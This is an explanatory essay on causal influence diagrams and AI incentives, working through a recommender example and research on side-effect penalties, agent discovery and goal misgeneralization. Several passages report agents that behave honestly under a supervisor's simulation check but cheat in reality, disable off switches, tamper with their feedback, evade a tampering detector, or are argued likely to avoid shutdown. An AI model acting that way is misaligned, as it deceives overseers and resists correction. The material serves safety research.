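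An analyst could do something similar with the recommender by splitting agitation into arousal, which brings clicks, and distress, which does not. Distress would then have no path to utility, so the criterion would classify it as a side effect. That may be the right description if posts can arouse people without distressing them, but otherwise the split only makes the recommender look better.

### Impact incentives

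Sometimes whether an optimal policy causes a harm matters more than why it does. Carey defines the impact incentive for these cases. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it further than the threshold from its value under the baseline, for at least one setting of the unmodelled factors.

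With helpful posts as the baseline, the optimal recommender raises agitation, complaints and lost sleep from 0 to 1. All three therefore have an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is weaker than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the variable and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. There need not be a path from the variable to utility. Utility must still depend on the decision, because otherwise every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, and an optimal agent would not have to change the variable.

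Carey describes the impact incentive as the more inclusive concept, which is true of graphs because every graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits an impact incentive on it. In a particular model with a particular baseline, however, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without an impact incentive. If agitation adds only 0.5 clicks, the optimal recommender shows helpful posts and causes none of the three harms. Compared with a baseline of dull posts, it then has no impact incentive on agitation or complaints, but the instrumental control incentives on both remain.

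Impact is also easier to measure. Carey's definition compares what would happen to the same person under two policies, and nobody can observe both outcomes. But Carey points out that one can instead compare the distributions of outcomes, which an experiment can estimate. A company could show provocative posts to one randomly chosen group and helpful posts to another, and compare how many people in each group slept badly.

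### Influence without intent

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a similar concept to study how AI systems change people's preferences. In that paper, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

The paper uses an objective that rewards only a policy's entropy, or the randomness of its choices, to show how a side effect differs from an instrumental control incentive. The optimal policy chooses completely at random, which may change people's preferences. A recommender with this objective would show dull, helpful and provocative posts equally often, so a third of its posts would agitate users. Its score would be the same if nobody became agitated, so it has no instrumental control incentive on agitation and no intention to cause it. But every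 optimal policy agitates more people than a policy of showing only dull posts.

Two other examples in the paper show that the same definition covers both means and side effects. In one, a system can expose a user to conspiracy theories. The user strongly objects the first time, and the system loses 100 points of reward, but the user then becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100 points for each further exposure. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, exposing the user is its best policy, and the change in the user's preferences is a means to the later reward. In the other example, a system that considers only the next step shows clickbait because it brings more immediate reward. Users become disillusioned with the recommendations, but their disillusionment is a side effect because it comes too late to affect the reward the system is maximising.

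Counting all influence has a drawback, because some of it is welcome. People use educational assistants and therapy chatbots partly to change. The paper considers an objective that forbids any departure from the way preferences would develop without the system. Under that objective, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of its examples.

### Penalties for impact

To prevent a side effect, designers can add to the objective a penalty that grows as a variable moves away from its baseline value. Carey points out that this penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects. The variable now affects the agent's utility through the penalty, so there is a path from the decision through the variable to utility.

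Suppose the recommender's designers subtract some number of clicks from its score if users lose sleep, with helpful posts as the baseline.

| Penalty for lost sleep | Optimal posts and score | Do users lose sleep? | Incentive on sleep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Provocative, 2.2 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 clicks | Provocative, 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 click | Helpful, 2.0 | No | Yes |

Without a penalty for lost sleep, users lose sleep and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on it. A small penalty makes lost sleep a side effect that lowers the recommender's utility, as complaints do. With a penalty of 1 click, users sleep well because the recommender has an incentive on their sleep. By the additive definition, it also intends to let them sleep, since provocative posts would again be the better choice if sleep were guaranteed. An instrumental control incentive shows that a variable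 matters to the agent's utility and that the agent can affect it. We would expect the same when an agent protects something, so the incentive is not in itself a sign of harm.

Designers may want such an incentive. Carey gives the example of political content creators who draw users towards extremism. A recommender with no incentive to influence users' opinions would have no reason to stop these creators, whereas a penalty for opinion drift would give it a reason to suppress their posts. A path-specific objective, which gives no credit for utility gained through users' opinions, would give it no reason to prevent this drift.

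However, the agent protects the variable's baseline value, which may not be what people want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it breaks. The penalty compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and in that case the vase would be broken. The agent can therefore collect its reward and then break the vase to reduce the penalty, a behaviour the paper calls offsetting. Breaking the vase is then a harm used as a means, and it is useful to the agent only because of a penalty meant to prevent side effects. The paper proposes penalising each change only once, when the agent receives the reward for it, so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later.

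Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem, because it gives the agent a reason to stop changes that it did not cause. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), agents had to create or remove patterns in a simulated environment, and some versions of the environment kept generating new patterns at random. A penalty for departing from the starting state made the agents more destructive towards these new patterns, since destroying them brought the environment closer to its starting state.

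Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to remove this reason to interfere. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, so it would lose reward by causing irreversible damage. On its own, this reward could also lead the agent to stop people from doing things that make those tasks harder. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count only tasks that would still have been possible under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere, and their agent also avoided interference in small grid-world tests.

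## Which decision problem should the diagram describe?

An analyst must draw a diagram before applying these definitions, and can often draw more than one for the same machine. Different diagrams can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the machine has an incentive to cause a harm, even if it performs its task perfectly.

### Arrows and nodes

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a variable X copies the decision D, which is 0 or 1. The utility can be written as X + D or as 2·D, and only the first requires an arrow from X to the utility. With either formula, the agent does best to choose 1, which gives a utility of 2. If D stayed at 1 but X had the value it takes under the other choice, 0, utility would fall to 1 with X + D but stay at 2 with 2·D, so only X + D produces an incentive on X.

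As with the recommender's logs, we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which formula is right. To find out which of the two diagrams is wrong, we would have to force X to 0 while the agent chooses 1, or read the code that computes the utility.

This works only if it is clear what forcing X to 0 would involve. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) advise modellers to include a variable only if they know how to measure it and intervene on it. Otherwise its causal relationships to other variables are ill-defined.

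The choice of nodes is harder, because two choices can both be correct. Suppose an agent has to fetch a file from a company's server, and can either break in or give up. If it breaks in, it gets the file, worth 1 point, and also corrupts the company's records. We can draw one node for entering the system and another for the damage to the company. The path from the decision through entry continues to the agent's utility, but the path to the damage ends at the damage node. The agent would still get its point if the records survived, so the damage is a side effect.

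Suppose we merge the entry and damage nodes into one node, "harmful break-in". Setting this node to the value it would have if the agent gave up removes both the entry and the damage, so the agent no longer earns its point. The merged diagram therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the harmful break-in, and the damage has become part of a means, even though the agent is the same. The diagram correctly shows that the agent gains from the break-in as a whole, but we can't conclude from this that the agent gains from the damage.

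Kenton and colleagues repeat Halpern and Hitchcock's rule that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. An agent can enter a system and leave its records intact, so entry and corrupted records can have separate nodes. But if the harm is that a stranger has obtained a private file, the agent cannot get the file without causing the harm. Separate nodes for the two would break the rule, and the harm is part of the means. The rule limits when we may separate outcomes, but it doesn't stop anyone from merging outcomes that could occur separately.

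### The agent and its utility

Analysts can also disagree about which part of a machine is the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state and chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the learner observes a state S and makes a decision D. The decision affects the next state, S′, which determines the reward R.

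It is natural to treat the whole learner as an agent that maximises R. The path D → S′ → R then admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state, S′. This fits the intuition that such a system may gain by shaping its future environment.

We could instead draw a diagram of the same machine that treats only the part of the program that picks the highest estimate as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate itself, the expected reward given S and D, which the program computes without using S′. The decision still affects the next state, S′, but no path leads from S′ to the estimate. The diagram therefore admits an impact incentive on S′ but no instrumental control incentive, and any harm to the next state looks like a side effect.

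Suppose the recommender from the running example is a Q-learner. After training, its estimates match the clicks each kind of post earns, so the highest is 2.2, for provocative posts. We then stop its learning and keep users calm while it shows provocative posts.

| What we treat as utility | Normally | With users kept calm | Incentive on agitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 2.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
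| Estimated clicks | 2.2 | 2.2 | No |

The estimate is 2.2 only because agitated users clicked more during training. If they had stayed calm, the estimate would be 1.0 and the recommender would show helpful posts. Carey makes the same point about the next state, where harmful influence may be finely tuned to the agent's objective even when the diagram shows no incentive. To find out whether training favoured provocative posts because they agitate people, we should therefore treat actual clicks as the utility. The diagram with estimated clicks is useful for predicting what the finished recommender would do if users later became calmer. It would keep showing provocative posts, because its estimates would not have changed.

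Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar objection that Christiano raised in 2019 about actor-critic systems, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If we don't model the actor as an agent, the diagram can lack any incentive on the state or the reward, although the system is clearly trying to influence both. In the diagram that Kenton and colleagues consider correct, the actor maximises the critic's estimate and the critic maximises its own accuracy. But this diagram has two agents, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only diagrams with one. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as a single agent does have the expected incentives, so a more detailed diagram isn't always more useful for identifying them.

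### The problem that a training algorithm solves

Analysts may agree about the agent and its reward and still diagram the wrong decision problem, because some training algorithms do not optimize for the highest reward in the actual environment. Two papers from the early 2020s showed this for reinforcement learning.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions are not always carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides them. It uses influence diagrams to describe the problem an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the causal structure of the environment it learns in. The algorithms it compares all aim at the same policies when nobody interferes, but overrides affect them differently.

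Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and favour those that earn more total reward. Overrides affect this total, so the agent can gain by avoiding them. It can steer towards situations with fewer overrides, for instance by disabling an off switch, or choose a policy that does not trigger them, for instance by appearing harmless to the supervisor.

Q-learning, by contrast, updates its estimates as if the best available action will be carried out at every later step. Its equations do not include the rule for overriding actions. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever overrode its actions, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

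A third algorithm, Sarsa, values the next state by a particular next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out. It accounts for future overrides but ignores the one that may affect its current action, so it can learn to avoid a supervisor but not to deceive one. It also has no stable solution in some environments.

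Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that the agent could choose to perform in a simulation or in reality. In 10% of cases, the environment put the agent in the setting it had not chosen. Completing the task honestly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

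| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8 points. Only evolution strategies beat this, by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because these agents cheat openly, which reveals that the reward is flawed.

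Ignoring overrides has a drawback, however. Two other small environments tested this. In one, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but in the other they drank whisky that made many of their later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

A diagram of the simulation task has a path from the policy through the supervisor's intervention to the reward, whichever algorithm trains the policy. For evolution strategies, this path correctly indicates a risk of deception. Q-learning, however, solves a problem that leaves out the supervisor, and more training only brings it closer to that problem's solution. The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action, so they do not directly apply to large neural networks.

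A year earlier, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, asked how to determine what an algorithm optimises from a description such as its code. They defined two kinds of incentive for learning algorithms, both of which belong to the training process rather than to a decision problem. Convergence incentives concern the policy that an algorithm eventually settles on, and update incentives concern the direction in which a single training step moves the policy on average.

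Uesato and colleagues studied tampering, where an agent corrupts the feedback it learns from. Suppose a supervisor rates the recommender's posts, giving 2 points to helpful ones and 0 to provocative ones. But showing a provocative post also disturbs the rating system and adds 10 points to the next rating. An ordinary learner would receive 10 points for provocative posts and 2 for helpful ones, so it would learn to show provocative posts.

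Their solution, decoupled approval, has the agent pick two actions independently. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If half the posts that the recommender shows are provocative, the supervisor adds the extra 10 points half the time, whichever post is being rated. Helpful posts then receive 2 + 5 = 7 points on average, and provocative ones 0 + 5 = 5. The 2-point difference is the supervisor's real preference, so tampering no longer gives an advantage.

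The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored their feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
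| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without a correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row could gain nothing from moving the blocks, so it disturbed them only as a side effect. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, reduced tampering to the same rate as that agent's. The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

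The correction in the table compensates for Q-learning updating some estimates more often than others. Agents trained with and without the correction received the same kind of feedback but learned different behaviour. Uesato and colleagues concluded that finding out what an algorithm optimises requires looking beyond the expected return. A diagram that shows only the task and the feedback would be the same for both versions of the algorithm.

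The proofs assume that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. Decoupling may fail if an action can specifically raise its own rating, as a post might by persuading the supervisor that such posts are good. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards provided the approval, so the results do not show how well people would rate actions that the agent never carried out.

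Later work on causal models took up both problems. *Discovering Agents*, which Ramana Kumar and Tom Everitt wrote with others after working on decoupled approval, proposes an experimental way to find out what a system optimises. It also redraws the diagram from Langlois and Everitt, where an information link runs from the override rule to the policy. A reader could take this link to mean that the agent sees the override before acting, but only the choice of policy depends on the rule.

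### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their main example, a mouse on ice goes left or right to look for cheese. It ends up on the side it chose with 75% probability, and the cheese is on the right with 90% probability. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time if it goes right, and 30% of the time if it goes left. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will go left instead, provided it can learn about the change. A rock blocking a pipe would not change its size if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

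The procedure works with mechanisms, the rules by which variables depend on their causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the system time to adapt, and checks which other mechanisms respond. If a variable's mechanism responds to such changes, but stops responding once the variable has no effects, the variable is a decision. If the agent responds to changes in a variable's mechanism even when that variable has no effects, the variable is a utility. The mouse's position is not a utility, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

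We can imagine the same experiments on the recommender. If we retrained it on users who stay calm, it would switch to helpful posts, which would show that its policy depends on how posts affect people's moods. Retraining it on users who sleep well would change nothing. But the recommender would also switch to helpful posts if the penalty for each complaint rose from 0.3 clicks to more than 0.5, even though complaints are only a side effect. The procedure can help us draw the right diagram, but we still need the comparisons between policies to tell a means from a penalized side effect.

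The experiments can also distinguish between situations that have the same ordinary diagram. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, based on a model of users' original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Their diagram has no path from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on which users the predictor learned from. If it learned from past users who became agitated, it will predict 2.2 clicks for provocative posts, and the recommender will show them. If it learned from people who had each seen too few posts to become agitated, it will predict at most 1.3, and the recommender will show helpful posts.

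If the predictor is trained on past click data, a change in how users react to posts would change the predictor and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as goal-directed influence on users. They conclude that the graphical criterion is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agents' policies depends on another mechanism. The predictor violates this condition, as do a Q-learner's estimates if we treat them as its utility.

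By this definition, the agent is often the training process rather than the policy it produces. A recommender with frozen estimates would not adapt to calmer users, but retraining would produce one that suited them. Kenton and colleagues compare this to a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would. A policy that noticed falling clicks and switched to helpful posts without retraining would count as an agent by itself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

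Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, which trained systems seldom do, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The procedure also wrongly classifies two agents as one when they maximise the same utility, as a robot and the person it assists might.

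Someone also has to choose the variables, and the choice affects the labels. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which determines the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. It labels the thermometer a decision if the blueprint is left out, and a utility if correctness is left out. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a different procedure, which adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value directly and not only through its effects. But this procedure also starts from a causal graph that someone has already drawn.

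Carey raised a further objection in a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post that presents the paper. To apply the procedure to a physical system, one must first decide which of its parts count as mechanisms, including what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that a reflex embodies a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat embodies its designers' decisions. He added that if a situation repeats many times, the variables divide naturally into mechanisms and ordinary variables. Two years later, Carey's thesis still listed the dependence on this division as a problem for further research.

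In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on the observer's choices. For example, an observer can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the optimal policy may depend on that choice. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

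We can ask about a particular harm without settling this dispute, because the question already determines some of the variables. To find out whether the agent in the break-in example damages the company's records as a means, we need a node for the damage alone, a node for what training rewarded, and a description of how the agent learned. We could then retrain it on servers where breaking in leaves the records intact. If it broke in just as often, the damage was probably not what made breaking in worthwhile.

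## What does an incentive imply about a policy that is not optimal?

The definition of an instrumental control incentive refers only to optimal policies, which training rarely produces. A trained policy may pursue the modelled goal imperfectly, like a recommender that aims for clicks but sometimes picks the wrong post. Or it may have learned a different goal, which it may pursue very well. A diagram is useful in both cases, but for nearly opposite reasons.

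### Pursuing the same goal imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues' soundness proof showed that if no path leads from the decision through a variable to utility, no policy, optimal or not, gains utility through that variable. For example, if no path leads from lost sleep to clicks, a recommender that picks posts at random gains no clicks through lost sleep, although it may still keep many people awake.

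What an incentive implies about a policy depends on the policy's regret, which is the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. In the running example, provocative posts earn 2.2 clicks per user per day, helpful posts 2.0 and dull posts 0. Without provocative posts, a recommender can earn at most 2.0 clicks, so one with regret below 0.2 must sometimes show them and agitate some users. A recommender with regret of exactly 0.2 need not, because it can show only helpful posts.

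If a share p of the recommender's posts is provocative and the rest are helpful, it gets 2.0 + 0.2·p clicks. Replacing helpful posts with dull ones only lowers this number. With a regret of R, the share of provocative posts must therefore be at least 1 − R/0.2. It can be at most 1 − R/2.2, when all the other posts are dull.

| Regret | Clicks | Smallest share of provocative posts | Largest share |
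|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2.15 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0% | 91% |

So of two recommenders that both earn 2.0 clicks, one may agitate nobody while the other shows provocative posts ten times out of eleven.

The threshold of 0.2 is the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy that avoids the harm. If helpful posts earned only 1.0 click, the threshold would be 1.2, and even a fairly poor click-maximiser would have to agitate people. The graph does not contain this number, so to predict a harm from good performance, an analyst also needs to know how well the best harmless policy performs.

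Agitation, complaints and lost sleep have the same threshold because provocative posts cause all three. A recommender with a regret below 0.2 must show some of these posts, and so must keep some users awake, although there is no incentive on sleep. The incentive on agitation also explains where the clicks come from. If nobody could become agitated, no policy would earn more than 2.0 clicks, so every policy that earns more gets some of its clicks through agitation.

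A suboptimal policy can also cause more harm than the optimal one. Suppose again that agitation adds only 0.5 clicks, so that provocative posts earn 1.5 and the optimal policy shows only helpful ones. A policy with a regret of 0.1 could then show provocative posts a fifth of the time, even though they earn fewer clicks.

### Rare situations and unfinished plans

Regret is usually an average over all the situations that arise in training, so it is a poor guide to rare ones. Suppose the recommender has provocative posts to offer on only one day in a hundred, when there is upsetting news. On that day the incentive on agitation is as strong as before, because the definition considers each decision context separately. But a recommender that ignores the provocative posts loses only 0.2 clicks on that day, or 0.002 clicks per day on average. Correcting this in training would gain very little, and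 a developer comparing averages of 2.002 and 2.000 would hardly notice the difference.

A good average also doesn't rule out bad behaviour on rare days. A recommender with an average regret of 0.022 is within about 1% of the optimum, yet it could do anything when the upsetting news arrives, since even dull posts would lose it only 2.2 clicks that day. Attempts to shut a system down may be just as rare in its training. If so, we could learn very little from its average score about how it responds to them.

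An agent may also be so bad at one step of a plan that the next step doesn't matter. If an agent always sets the first digit of Carey's combination lock to 8 instead of 9, no second digit changes its reward, so it can't learn that the second digit is useful. Once it learns to start with 9, one second digit in ten opens the lock, and the incentive on the second digit appears.

For problems with several decisions, Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision. The incentive may be present whatever the agent does at its other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy, optimal or not. Each version implies the next. The incentive on the lock's second digit exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy. If no path satisfies the graphical criterion, even the weakest version is absent.

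An agent can acquire an incentive to do harm by getting better at something else. For example, an agent gains nothing from being able to delete a server's logs until it can get into the server. Even if a test shows that a weak policy does not exploit an incentive, a more skilled successor with the same goal and environment may do so.

### The same behaviour with a different goal

So far the recommender has pursued clicks, well or badly. Now suppose training has produced a recommender whose learned goal is to keep users awake. Only provocative posts do this, so it shows them every time and earns 2.2 clicks. Its regret is zero, and it makes the same choices in training as a recommender that pursues clicks.

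To find out what this recommender uses as a means, we have to redraw the diagram with its learned goal as the utility. The table does this for three possible goals.

| Learned goal | Agitation | Complaints | Lost sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Means | Side effect that costs clicks | Side effect |
| Lost sleep | Side effect | Side effect | The goal itself |
| Complaints | Side effect | The goal itself | Side effect |

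All three recommenders show the same posts in training.

The diagram has no path from lost sleep to clicks, so the recommender gains no clicks by keeping people awake. This was the most dependable result for imperfect policies, but it does not rule out deliberate harm here, because the recommender is not pursuing clicks. We have to assume that a trained policy pursues the utility in the diagram before we can conclude from the missing path that it will not deliberately keep people awake.

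### The agent that ran past the coin

This possibility matters because training does not reliably produce policies with the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

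Researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 different game levels for 200 million time steps, and it learned to reliably reach the coin at the end of each level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues an unintended goal there.

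The large number of levels didn't help, because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

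An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the raw success rate can overstate how much the agent pursues the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. The paper also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward there, and this agent did turn back for coins it had passed.

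The original agent might have learned to pursue the wall at the end rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the same network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the policy had thus learned different wrong goals, so predicting the agent's behaviour from the system's own estimates of reward would have given the wrong answer.

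Another of their experiments bears more directly on means and ends. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it got distracted by the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the ones it had already collected.

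In training, a diagram of this task has a path from the agent's decisions through keys to reward, and there is an incentive on keys. In the test, once the agent has enough keys for the remaining chests, another key adds no reward, so there is no longer an incentive to collect more. The agent collects them anyway because it has come to pursue keys, which were a means to reward in training, for their own sake. A recommender might likewise come to pursue agitation for its own sake, and would then keep agitating people after this stopped producing clicks.

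These agents were small networks, each trained in about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and they provide little evidence about how often today's far larger systems learn the wrong goal. They do show that a policy can do very well in training, keep its skills in a new situation and pursue the wrong goal there.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether an agent is incompetent or pursuing a different goal. They compared two explanations of an agent's movements in a simple grid: it was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule without one. Their method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to where the target used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that knew only one route and moved at random off it. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments and requires deciding in advance which goals are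 plausible.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

Alexander Turner had made the general point in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses reward to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to rewarded actions. This works even if the network does not represent the reward or aim at it. If a recommender picks a post because it is likely to keep people awake, and the post gets many clicks, the algorithm strengthens the recommender's tendency to pick posts that keep people awake.

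In a causal influence diagram, a utility node containing the training reward represents what training strengthened, which may differ from what the trained policy pursues. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, agrees that agents often do not adopt the training reward as their own utility, especially when used in situations unlike their training. According to Levine, a theory that could predict an agent's actual utility from its training would be an important advance, but does not exist yet.

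Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, answer Turner's objection by arguing that one may not need to know the agent's goal. They consider every goal for which the trained agent's actions would have been optimal in all the situations it met in training. In CoinRun, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They then ask what an agent with such a goal would do in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

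The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent gets 5 points for being shut down, 1 point for each visit to room A and 0 for each visit to room B. It can shut down only once but can visit a room repeatedly. Because it discounts later rewards, all its future visits to one room count as much as three immediate ones. Shutting down is worth 5 points and staying in room A is worth 3, so the agent shuts down.

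Swapping the values of shutdown and room A makes shutting down worth 1 point and staying in room A worth 15, so the agent carries on. If shutdown is swapped with room B instead, shutting down is worth 0 and room B is worth 15, so the agent again carries on. The agent never encountered shutdown or either room in training, so all three goals fit its past behaviour equally well, and two of the three lead it to avoid shutdown. With n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n out of n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine rooms.

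The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The least plausible is that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. If that were true, the value of a level with the coin in the middle would be unrelated to the value of any other level, and agents would head for many different places. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents from different random starting points and got the same behaviour each time. Training evidently produces some goals more often than others, and nobody has shown that the 90% figure still holds when it does.

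A second problem is the requirement that the agent's behaviour in training be optimal for its learned goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner instead. When they spread the cheese over a somewhat larger area, so that going to the corner no longer always worked, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Its goal was therefore outside the set of goals that Krakovna and Kramar assume training can produce.

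The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. If the agent lost a point at every step it carried on, returning to the same room repeatedly would keep lowering its total reward, and shutting down could easily be the better choice. The proof further assumes that the agent cannot reach any situation from training once it faces the new choice. When developers include shutdown instructions in training, they remove some of the goals that favour resisting those instructions, and the theorem does not cover that case. It also does not cover the recommender's choice of posts, because the recommender saw all three kinds in training.

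Despite these objections, the idea has a more modest use. An analyst can replace the utility node with each goal that might plausibly explain the behaviour in training, one at a time, and check whether the harm lies on a path to it. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal that takes time to achieve, so predicting it doesn't depend much on which goal the agent has learned. But predicting agitation requires evidence about the goal, because agitation is a means if the goal is clicks and a side effect if the goal is lost sleep or complaints.

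Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a principle for deciding which goals belong on the list in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They expect training to produce motivations that lead to behaviour which gets those motivations selected. Seeking reward is one such motivation. Another is an unrelated long-term goal, if the system behaves well in training to gain influence later. A set of habits, each triggered by its own circumstances, can also score well without any single goal behind it.

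A recommender of any of these types could earn 2.2 clicks. Selection on behaviour alone cannot distinguish them, so a prediction also needs an account of which motivations training finds most easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to find goals that depend on simple features, or that the agent achieves more often than the intended goal. Keys are an example of the second kind, because an agent that is still learning picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

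### What competence implies about knowledge

We might be able to infer more from a very capable policy. If a recommender chooses well whatever the circumstances, it must somehow take account of how posts affect people. Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment and must make good decisions there without experimenting first. The doctor can do this only by knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

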